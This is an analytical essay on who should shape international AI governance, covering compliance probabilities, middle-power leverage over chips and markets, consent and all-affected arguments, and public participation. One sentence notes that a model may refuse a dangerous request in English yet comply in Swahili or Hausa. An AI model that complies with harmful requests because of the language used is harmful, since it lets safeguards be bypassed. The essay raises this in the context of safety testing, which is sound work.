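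How much the rules in frontier states matter depends on the danger. If people lose control of a system more capable than any before it, that system will almost certainly be in a frontier state, so the rules there matter most. But if the danger is a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, the capability required stays fixed while the cost of building such a model falls. If frontier developers are only a few months ahead, defenders have only those months to prepare. The cost of building superintelligence might eventually fall in the same way. Keeping the first few systems under control would not stop other developers from reaching the same level later, though by then safe systems might help to contain dangerous ones.

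Downloadable models also spread partly because companies in frontier states choose to release them. The two that AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both Chinese, and China's government could forbid such releases without consulting countries such as Kenya. So far, these models are mainly a reason to include China. They become a reason to include many other states once people there can build or fine-tune dangerous models themselves.

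### Weakest links and best shots

Economists call a task a weakest-link problem if the result depends on whoever does it worst. If each family on an island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. In a best-shot problem, the result depends on whoever does best. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine, one success can protect everyone.

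Abungu and colleagues open their paper by quoting the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who claim that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, compare weak rules in one region to a hole in a bucket. Their example is the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, when milk containing the toxic chemical melamine harmed more than 300,000 children and 24 countries banned the products. The problem may be worse with AI, because customs officers can't stop a file that people have already copied as they can a shipment of milk.

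Adan gives a better example, software that helps design biological molecules. Some of these tools need little computing power, so developers in many countries may already be able to build one that would help someone make a weapon. If one country fails to stop such a tool from being published, people everywhere can use it.

Superintelligence poses both best-shot and weakest-link problems. Finding a reliable way to give it the right goals is closer to a best-shot problem, because one laboratory could find a method and others could copy it. Including 30 countries that do little AI research would not speed up that search much. Getting every developer to use the method is a weakest-link problem, and its difficulty depends on how many countries could host a developer that refuses.

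Suppose each state able to host a dangerous project complies with the rules with probability 0.98. With three such states, the chance that all of them comply is 0.98³, or about 0.94. With 30, it is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. The table shows the results for more reliable states.

| Chance that each state complies | All 3 comply | All 30 comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
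| 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Inclusion helps only if it raises compliance. Inviting 27 more governments to a conference leaves the chance that all 30 comply at 0.55 if each is still 98% reliable afterwards. If taking part raised each state's reliability to 99%, that chance would rise to 0.74. For all 30 to be as likely to comply as three states at 98%, each would have to be 99.8% reliable.

The calculation assumes that every state is equally reliable and acts independently of the others, and neither assumption is likely to hold. Governments copy one another, and if all 30 did what the most powerful state did, the chance that all complied would be 0.98 again. Frontier states may also be less reliable than the rest, because they have more to gain from breaking the rules. If three frontier states each complied with probability 0.90 and the other 27 with probability 0.999, the chance that all 30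 complied would be about 0.71, and nearly all the risk of a violation would come from the three frontier states. A violation would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, since other states might notice it and stop the project.

Frontier states could also try to keep the number of states able to build dangerous AI at three, by restricting chip exports and keeping model weights secret. That would reduce the risk more than a modest rise in compliance among 30 such states. But the number becomes harder to keep low as dangerous systems become cheaper to build, so the case for including other countries depends on how long the restrictions would work.

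### Whether early inclusion makes states comply

Adan argues that governments are more likely to stay committed if they take part from the start and feel valued. Their presence also keeps negotiators from setting terms that other countries will later refuse. Her examples are the failed treaties on investment and counterfeiting, which had opponents inside and outside the negotiating countries.

The history of drug patents supports her second point. Abungu and colleagues recount how the TRIPS agreement of the 1990s required countries to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. HIV was then spreading through South Africa, Brazil and other countries where many patients could not afford patented drugs. Developing countries, led by South Africa, argued that public health came before patents. In 2001, the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments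 could license other companies to make a patented drug without its owner's consent. In 2003, they agreed that countries unable to make their own could import the copies. Developing countries had formally taken part in the original trade talks, but they lacked the influence to get their main concern into the text.

Taking part does not guarantee that a country will accept the result. India helped negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, but it considered the outcome unequal and never signed the treaty. It later built nuclear weapons. Podar and colleagues cite the UN's 2018 migration pact as a warning that agreements need broad support. Several governments withdrew from that pact before its adoption, even though almost every UN member had taken part in the negotiations.

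Including more countries can also weaken the rules. In the talks on the 2015 Paris climate agreement, India was the third-largest emitter of carbon dioxide and spoke for much of the developing world. It insisted that rich countries cut emissions first. The agreement calls on developed countries to take the lead with absolute cuts, but only encourages developing countries to move towards them. An AI treaty that gave some countries lighter duties would sacrifice little safety as long as those countries had no dangerous projects, but it would sacrifice more as capabilities spread.

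Governments may want lighter rules for AI too. Abungu and colleagues warn that if leaders in the Global South come to see highly capable AI as essential for development, they may support weaker international rules and relax their own. They propose including these countries early and informing officials about the dangers. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) try to inform officials in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They argue that such AI could take away the advantage of cheap labour, worsen armed conflicts, strengthen dictators and possibly cause extinction. A finance minister who doubts the extinction risk may still worry about losing a call-centre industry. Countries are probably more likely to comply because they share an interest in avoiding these harms than because they are grateful for being included early.

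### Whether exclusion creates rival blocs

If Western countries leave out the Global South, Adan argues, China may fill the gap. In 2023 she pointed to its Belt and Road investments and a new AI study group within BRICS. Competition for influence has since become more open. In *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future*, Okolo (2026) describes the United States and China as competing for influence over AI in Africa, each with its own approach to building local capacity. According to an essay from the Geneva Graduate Institute, governments and others proposed four models of AI governance within a fortnight in July 2026. The essay objects that countries unlikely ever to host a frontier laboratory are in effect being asked to choose someone else's approach.

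Rival blocs would make a catastrophe more likely if companies could move to whichever had the laxer rules. Podar and colleagues compare this to the toxic waste trade of the 1980s and 1990s, when companies in rich countries shipped waste to poorer countries with weaker environmental laws. Governments responded with the Basel Convention, which controls such shipments. An AI company could similarly move a risky training run abroad, although it would need a country with enough chips and electricity.

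But the United States and China would be rivals even if every other country had a seat, and the UN already offers one to all its members, so exclusion is not the main cause of the division. Other countries also don't have to join either side permanently. Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are not great powers, and Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls some of them "technological swing states" because they can operate between the United States and China. An excluded swing state might bring a rival's rules to its region, but it might just buy from both.

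### What outsiders know

Adan notes that people in the Global South have built up expertise through work such as collecting and labelling data, and have faced AI problems that are less common in rich countries. Podar and colleagues give the example of M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile money service. It lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty but also exposed users to new kinds of fraud, so Kenyan officials learned early how a digital system can help and harm people without bank accounts.

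This knowledge is most useful against fraud, manipulation and other misuse. Testers who speak Swahili or Hausa might find that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but complies when the same request is made in their language. Experience with mobile payments seems less likely to help anyone control a superintelligence.

South Africa has more directly relevant experience. Abungu and colleagues point out that it built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, which gave it unusual authority in later disarmament talks. Its officials know what it takes for a government to give up a powerful technology and let outsiders verify it. Negotiators of an agreement to limit frontier AI would need that kind of knowledge, although they could also get it by hiring a few South African experts.

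### What leverage outsiders have

For countries that do not build frontier AI, the most obvious source of leverage is their buying power. Pearls and Irritations' *How to rebuild what the great powers broke*, an opinion article, puts the share of world GDP at 34% for middle powers in the Global North and 18% for those in the Global South. Together they exceed the combined share of the United States (27%) and China (17%). AI companies would not want to lose those markets. But if these countries stopped buying, their own firms would have to compete without the best AI. Like the EU's AI Act, the threat of a boycott would also do little about models that a company uses only internally.

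Hosting a data centre gives a government direct legal power over a company's equipment. Abungu and colleagues expected some training to move to the Global South, because a training run, unlike a chatbot, does not have to be near its users. India and Brazil already had 4% of the world's data centres in 2021, and Amazon and Microsoft have each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of capacity in India. A host government could require reports of large training runs and send inspectors without warning. But companies can choose another site, and governments competing for investment may offer lenient rules.

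Some countries also have influence because they supply minerals. *Whose Middle Power Moment?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs, credits Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia with leverage over strategic resources. Withholding minerals would take effect slowly, though, because chipmakers could use their stocks while they looked for other suppliers, and it would also hurt carmakers and other industries.

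A few rich non-frontier states have much stronger leverage through the chip supply. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Frontier developers could not quickly replace either if it stopped supplying them. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. Both suppliers also depend on the United States, Taiwan above all for its defence, so they are unlikely to use this leverage against American companies.

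Data work is the least convincing source of leverage. Workers in low-wage countries do much of the judging of models' answers for post-training. Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, reportedly paid workers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments raise minimum wages and taxes on this work, which would make highly capable AI more expensive to develop, though they concede that the leading companies may just pay the extra cost.

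A rough calculation suggests that they would. Suppose a developer used 10,000 such workers at $16 a day for 250 days a year. Doubling their wages would cost an extra $40 million a year, or 0.1% of what Anthropic now spends annually on computing. Higher wages would be good for the workers, but they would not slow frontier AI development. They might even make AI less safe, because a company might respond by using less human feedback, which Abungu and colleagues call arguably the best method yet found for aligning models.

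Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and developing countries have used their numbers to shape institutions before. For example, the Group of 77, their negotiating bloc, won decision-making by consensus in the UN's trade and development body. Developing countries could likewise shape an AI institution's mandate and budget, although a General Assembly vote cannot force the United States or China to stop a training run.

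### What India, Singapore and Kenya could do

India has the most options of the three. Abungu and colleagues propose that it set safety conditions for using government supercomputers such as AIRAWAT, which ranked 75th in the world in 2023. Anyone training a large model on one would have to report the run and pause it if the model showed dangerous abilities or signs of misalignment. Private operators would have to monitor large runs and check who their customers were. India also has many skilled AI developers, so it could require those who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess the risks and report them to a government agency. It could also make its support for an international treaty conditional on access to AI, much as it did with emissions in the Paris talks.

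Singapore has little land but a lot of influence over what companies build on it. In 2023, its government chose four data-centre operators, including Microsoft, to share 80 megawatts of new capacity. A government that already decides who may build could make safety reporting a condition. Singapore could also bring the rivals together. Google and Meta run research centres there alongside Alibaba and Huawei, according to the Atlas Institute (2025), which adds that other countries could not fully copy a model that depends on Singapore's wealth and position. (The 2023 paper counts Singapore as part of the Global South, while the 2024 one does not.)

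Kenya has few AI developers of its own, so its practical options are more modest. It could protect data workers, including any who report that a model is behaving dangerously. Its cybercrime law already requires reports of incidents, and parliament could extend that duty to AI systems. Kenya could also help form a common African position, as African states did on medicines. Abungu and colleagues suggest that donors could use aid and loan conditions to encourage countries to tax data work, but this would rely on donors' leverage over Kenya rather than Kenya's own.

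All three would need regulators able to enforce these rules. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI by the end of 2024. They also doubt that domestic rules could protect people from AI developed abroad, because users can get around a block with software that hides their location. They therefore recommend trying to influence how companies develop AI now, through groups of experts who advise governments and coalitions that press the leading companies and Western states.

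### A coalition of middle powers

One middle power has too little weight to change how frontier states behave, but several together might have enough. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good?* argues that none can meaningfully shift AI governance alone. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to help reshape the international order. A coalition could combine different kinds of leverage. The Netherlands and Japan supply chipmaking equipment, India and the European Union have large markets, and Brazil has minerals. They could agree to supply, host and buy from only companies that let outsiders inspect their most capable models. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) plans to study how small coalitions could use bottlenecks in the AI supply chain in roughly this way.

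To succeed, the coalition would only have to make the companies prefer inspections to losing chips and customers, which would not require stopping frontier development. The September Call for Control shows that such countries can agree on a text, but its signatories made requests and threatened no penalty.

The main doubt is whether members would stay together. Each would benefit from a safer world whether or not it joined in the pressure, but joining would mean losing sales or getting access to AI later. Washington could offer one country cheaper chips to leave, and the others would then have less reason to stay. SAIIA adds that Carney did not make clear whether the appeal was only to the usual Western middle powers or also to states in the Global South, whose relationship to the existing order is different. Including the Global South would add India's market, but the coalition would then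 have to satisfy governments that want access to AI more than limits on it.

Much of the advice to middle powers assumes that they will look after themselves. In Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) include specialising in one part of the supply chain among their four strategies. They consider deliberate alignment with either the United States or China the most coherent path for many of these countries, and suggest that they trade their special capabilities to AI companies for guaranteed access to models. *Africa's middle-power conundrum*, from the Institute for Security Studies, says that Africa's leading states should turn niche assets into leverage and not pretend they can build a "third way". In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting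 frontier AI to their own economies and governments, but leave open what could durably guarantee their access to imported AI.

A country can follow this advice and still support strict safety rules, but it cannot use the same leverage for both. If the Netherlands promises its chip equipment, or India its market, in return for access to AI, that country can no longer credibly threaten to withhold it over safety. The coalition would therefore be most plausible if its members saw dangerous AI as a more immediate threat than falling behind. A serious incident could persuade them, if it left them time to act.

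## The fairness case for a say by those exposed to the risk

A country with no chips, minerals or large market to bargain with would still lose everyone if a superintelligence caused human extinction. Frontier states could probably manage without its help, so there is little practical reason to include it. Under the fairness argument, it should still have a say, because its people bear the risk, hardly any of them have agreed to bear it, and people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

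### Consent to a risk that falls on everyone

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asks them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, complains that OpenAI's Sam Altman has asked few or none of the other eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

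The first nuclear test, in 1945, is one earlier case of this kind. Before the test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but their written report still recommended more work on the question. By then the project had already carried out the test, without asking the public. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead.

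In medicine, consent means that a patient can refuse an operation. Applying the same rule to AI would give every person on Earth a veto. If one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals, and any one of them could stop the project. Häggström accepts that such a rule would halt technical progress. He calls instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. But an American election cannot give consent on behalf of Kenyans, so national elections would not be enough.

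People also accept many risks without being asked. A pedestrian never agreed to the danger from cars, but she probably rides in them and buys food delivered by lorry. Exposing someone to a risk seems fairer when it is part of an arrangement that also benefits her. An AI project could meet that standard if its benefits reached the people it endangered. The complaint about consent is therefore strongest if a few companies or countries keep most of the gains.

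People also disagree about how much risk the gains are worth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He puts his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers. Someone who agreed with him about all the facts could still choose a much lower number. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release had a 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

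### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle is the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to Roman law. They report that the political philosopher Robert Goodin gave an especially demanding version in 2007, in which everyone in the world would have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

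In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin explains why national elections once seemed good enough. People dealt mostly with others who lived nearby, so a country's borders contained nearly everyone its government affected. This is no longer true. He would leave local matters to local voters and create a higher tier of government, with limited powers, in which people affected by another country's decisions could vote. Under this arrangement, the higher tier would decide whether a company may train a potentially uncontrollable AI system, while Oslo's voters would still decide whether their city uses AI to schedule its buses.

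One difficulty with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is deciding who counts as affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy gives the example of someone who buys a candy bar when he could have sent the money to poor people in South Asia. If failing to help people affects them, the principle would give them a say in his purchase, and nobody could decide anything alone. The entry dismisses the principle as "a conversation starter".

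This is a good objection to the principle as a general rule, but it is weaker here because killing someone affects them on any definition. The harder problem is that almost any action has some tiny chance of starting a catastrophe. Häggström would ignore a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but points out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. A threshold has to be set somewhere between the two, and choosing it also affects everyone.

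The meaning of "having a say" is also unclear. A voice is a right to be heard, but the people in charge can ignore what they hear. A vote has to be counted but can lose. A veto lets one participant block a decision. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that fair negotiation might be enough. If American factories cause acid rain in Canada, Canada can bargain for cleaner factories or compensation without Canadians voting in American elections. But compensation is no use after extinction, so the negotiation would have to happen before anyone took the risk, and the weaker side would need some way to refuse.

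Giving every state a veto makes the default hard to change. The veto helps AI companies if they may continue until every state agrees to stop them, but it helps those who want them to stop if the companies must first get every state's permission. Even if each of the UN's 193 members had only a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all would agree would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. Requiring a large majority instead would make agreement easier to reach and still prevent one or two governments from deciding for everyone.

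Some philosophers would give more votes to people with more at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each vote by how much the decision affects the voter, and also giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. Goodin warns that people would exaggerate their stakes to get more votes. He prefers one vote each in a body that handles many subjects, because a person with little at stake in one decision will have more at stake in another. A body that dealt only with AI could not rely on stakes evening out in this way. But when the danger is extinction, each person has one life to lose, which is a good reason for equal votes.

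### People who do not exist yet

Future people seem to be a serious problem for the all-affected principle, because they cannot vote. Reserving seats for their representatives would not really solve this, since future people could never vote those representatives out. Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, argues that the problem is not real, because political decisions do not affect, in the ordinary sense, people in the distant future.

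His argument starts from the fact that large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, no one alive would have been born if earlier decisions had been different. If we choose a policy that leaves people living then poorer, they cannot say another policy would have made them richer, because under that policy they would never have been born. If humanity dies out, no future people will exist to complain.

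Tännsjö does not conclude that extinction would be acceptable. He thinks a decision can be wrong without wronging any particular person, but that this must be shown by moral argument, not by counting the interests of those affected. Someone who believes it would be a terrible loss if future generations never existed can therefore say so in the debate, but cannot claim votes on behalf of those generations.

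Children alive today already have interests, but in most countries they cannot vote. If superintelligence arrives within a few decades, most of the people it might kill have already been born, so the fairness argument does not depend on future generations.

### Who defined the danger

Some critics think the unfairness began earlier, when a small group decided what counted as an existential risk. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three uncommon beliefs: that people should explore becoming something more than human, that the best future contains the greatest total wellbeing, and that effects on the distant future often matter most.

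These beliefs affect which outcomes count as disasters. Under Bostrom's fuller account of existential risk, permanently failing to reach an advanced stage of technology is an existential catastrophe. A billion years of peaceful, fair and sustainable life without much new technology would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes the second belief. They also note that the main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of the funding comes from very rich donors.

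One worry is that a narrow group will recommend dangerous remedies. Bostrom has discussed a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities can stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation. Fear of extinction could also give governments an excuse for emergency powers. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war led to far more secrecy and gave the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. An AI emergency could concentrate power in a similar way, and a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe.

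The criticism applies much more to the idea of humanity's lost "potential" than to extinction. Cremer and Kemp think most people would probably agree that extinction should be avoided, and they recommend studying its likelihood separately from the question of what future is best. Their complaint that the field treats a halt to dangerous technology as unrealistic is also out of date, because some of the people most worried about AI, including those at MIRI, now campaign for one. Still, a group that is right about the danger could choose a remedy most people would reject, so the public has reason to take part in that choice too.

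### Unequal vulnerability

In their AI Now Institute essay *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale argue that the usual definition of existential risk focuses too much on a single event that destroys everyone. In their view, how much a danger matters depends on both the danger itself and how vulnerable people are. Their examples are autonomous weapons used in Libya, call-centre workers in the Philippines who may lose their jobs to chatbots, and the mining and electronic waste that come with AI hardware. A country with weak public services and little unemployment support would find it harder to recover from any of these.

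They go further and claim that such harms equal the catastrophes other authors fear in size and moral importance. This is hard to accept if those catastrophes include everyone's death, in the Philippines as well as in California. But they are right that vulnerability matters for anything less than extinction. If an AI-caused disaster shut down world trade for two years, a country that imports most of its food and medicine could lose a large part of its population while a richer one survived on its reserves.

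A newer argument concerns people whom automated systems cannot assess. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, expect AI to take over more decisions about credit, insurance, contracts and public programmes. Such systems favour people with stable identity records and traceable transactions. A tailor who works for cash might be refused a loan because the system has no data on her, even though her business is sound. Without the loan she produces fewer records, so the next system has even less data on her. She could be excluded long before a robot could do her job.

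In their worst case, the whole economy stops needing people like her. Colonial powers exploited the populations they ruled but depended on their labour. A fully automated economy might use a poor country's land and minerals without needing its workers, its customers or its government's cooperation. This resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that it reaches poor people first. Lechuga López and Lara think the most likely outcome is less extreme, with AI deepening existing inequality. They also expect rich people in poor countries to stay connected to the automated economy, so giving a government a seat would not necessarily help its poorest citizens.

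Nobody has properly tested this hypothesis, and the opposite could happen. Mobile money gave many Kenyans without bank accounts their first financial record, and AI might provide new ways to assess people who have no formal records. But if poor people are more likely to lose their influence, they have a stronger claim to a say before that happens, because afterwards they would have little left to bargain with.

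### If everyone would die, does it matter who decides?

Defenders of a small group can reply that extinction would kill American and Chinese leaders along with everyone else. Those leaders therefore already have every reason to prevent it, and including Kenya would add no interest that isn't already represented.

The trouble with this reply is that people who face the same loss can expect very different gains. Suppose people in a frontier state value a successful superintelligence at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, while people elsewhere, who expect little of the benefit, value it at a hundredth. The first group would find going ahead worthwhile at any risk below about 9%, and the second only below about 1%. At a 5% risk, the frontier state would choose to go ahead and the others would not, although everyone's life is equally at stake. Similarly, the passengers in Häggström's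 example would expect to be asked even though the driver would also die in the crash.

The reply also applies only to extinction. A dictatorship, a disaster that some countries survive, or a gradual loss of influence could leave the people who made the decision much better off than everyone else.

A second reply is that ordinary people know too little about AI. Experts are clearly better at some parts of the problem, such as testing whether a model can break into a computer, but that doesn't mean they should decide how much danger is acceptable. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than the patient, but the patient still decides whether to have it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites several philosophers who defend democracy without denying that experts know more. One of them, Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano), holds that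 institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise.

Others argue that large groups also make better decisions. Cremer and Kemp rely on research suggesting that a varied group can solve problems better than a more uniform group of stronger individuals. Tännsjö cites an older result, Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. How well the public would decide a question about superintelligence therefore depends on what people have learned beforehand, and on whether they all learned it from the same misleading source.

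The case for public control also depends on what is being decided. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers who should choose the values built into AI systems. Anyone who argues that only democracy can make that choice legitimate has to show, among other things, that an AI system's rules can coerce its users and that experts could not prevent unjustified coercion. Coercion is difficult to show for a chatbot, because a user who dislikes its refusals can try another. It would be much easier to show for a superintelligence that ran the courts or the economy, because people could not go elsewhere.

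### What the public wants

The Statement on Superintelligence would make public support a condition for building the technology. The text on the Future of Life Institute's page for the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute launched the statement on October 22, 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, while the institute's list of open letters shows 134,015, perhaps because the two counts come from different dates.

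The signatories include Bengio and Hinton, and people who seldom agree about politics, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement does call for a prohibition, though one that could be lifted.

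Scientists and the public would each have a kind of veto, since neither could lift the prohibition alone. The statement does not define a broad consensus or specify who would measure it or which public has to agree. The outcome could depend on whether agreement requires a majority worldwide, a majority in every country or a majority of Americans.

The evidence published with the statement concerns only Americans. In the institute's poll, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95% may include people who were unsure or wanted fast development with some rules. The Future of Life Institute's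 *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a later poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. Both polls come from an organisation that campaigns for these policies, and few people will say they oppose safety or oversight when they are asked about it without any drawbacks.

Surveys in other countries cover AI in general. In 2025 the Pew Research Center questioned adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while 39% of Americans agreed.

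These results partly support the objection that a wider vote could speed up AI development. Voters in the Global South may, like many of their governments, put access to AI ahead of protection from it. Lechuga López and Lara describe a best case in which a person's birthplace no longer limits access to expert advice, and many voters would want to reach it soon. But someone can like AI products without accepting a chance of extinction, and could want a medical AI now and superintelligence much later or never.

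If an informed public chose to take the risk, supporters of the fairness argument could not use it to justify overruling that choice. They could still try to persuade people, or argue that no majority may risk the lives of those who voted against it. Goodin accepts limits of this kind, since he thinks there are things no government should be allowed to do. Anyone who supports public participation only because they expect it to slow AI down is relying on a prediction about voters, which the surveys suggest could be wrong in some countries.

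### How the public could take part

National parliaments are the most practical place to start, because they already exist and have legal powers. A parliament in a frontier state could require companies to get permission before a dangerous training run. Parliaments in other states could question ministers about their position in international talks and reject any resulting treaty, as the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in 2012. But this gives the public a say only where elections are free, which they are not in China, one of the two frontier states.

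Citizens' assemblies can include people whom elections leave out. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population. Members then have time to hear experts and discuss a question before making recommendations. Cremer and Kemp want policies on existential risk to go through such assemblies. As evidence, they cite climate assemblies, which have recommended wide-ranging policies to cut emissions.

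In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab also held a deliberation about AI with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered a survey before and after reading balanced briefing material, talking in small online groups and putting questions to experts. Majorities supported letting chatbots behave like humans and remember past conversations, as long as users were told. The exercise shows that ordinary people in different countries can discuss rules for AI in some detail. But Meta chose the subject, the participants did not discuss whether anyone should build superintelligence, and the company was free to ignore their answers.

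A worldwide assembly could put that question to people directly. In 2021, organisers of a Global Assembly on the climate chose 100 members by a lottery based on where people live. If an AI assembly of that size reflected the world's population today, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States, while Kenya would have one or none. A larger assembly would represent small countries better but cost more to translate and run. Whatever the assembly's size, its members would need protection from governments that wanted to tell them what to say.

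An assembly's recommendations have little effect unless somebody has to respond to them. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion mattered because parliament took up its recommendations and then held a referendum. An assembly on superintelligence could have a weaker but still useful power, such as requiring governments to explain publicly why they were allowing a project that most assembly members had rejected.

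### Whether companies should have seats

AI companies know things that nobody else does, such as how their agents behave during training, so a governing body that never heard from them would make worse decisions. Some international organisations go further and let business vote. Each country sends four delegates to the International Labour Organization's annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, each with a vote.

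The all-affected principle gives a weaker case for giving companies a vote than it may seem to. AI rules affect a company's staff and shareholders, but they can already vote as citizens, so a separate company vote would count their interests twice. Fung and Gray note that many supporters of the principle would apply it to companies' own decisions, which would give outsiders more influence over OpenAI.

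Companies also have a conflict of interest, since they would be voting on limits to their own products. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty addresses a similar problem by requiring governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. AI has many good uses that tobacco lacks, so excluding the companies altogether would be a mistake. A fairer rule would require them to give evidence and answer questions, then leave the room before the vote.

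## Who has taken part in international talks so far

Most governments have had little part in the main international talks about AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined membership in seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Of the UN's 193 members, seven had joined all of the initiatives and 118 had joined none.

### What the counts measure

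The seven initiatives were:

- the AI principles of the OECD (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

The seven countries that had joined every initiative are the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have done so, because one of the initiatives is a G7 statement. The number of absent countries is more informative, since nearly all of them are in three regions.

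| UN regional group | Members | Members in none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 (89%) |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 (81%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 (4%) |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

Many of these countries have small AI industries, but nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations, according to a presentation by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI.

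The result also depends on which initiatives the body chose. It left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which come from organisations that nearly every country belongs to. It also left out China's initiatives. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that around 40 states, mainly from the Global South, joined workshops under China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and about 100 sent representatives to a related group on building AI capacity. So many of the 118 were discussing AI in other forums, though mostly not in the meetings about the dangers of frontier systems.

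The count dates from 2024, but the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) still cited it in November 2025. The count would be lower today, because 86 countries endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026. Only 75 UN members had joined any of the seven initiatives, so if all 86 countries are UN members, at least 11 of them were newcomers, and 107 members did not endorse the declaration.

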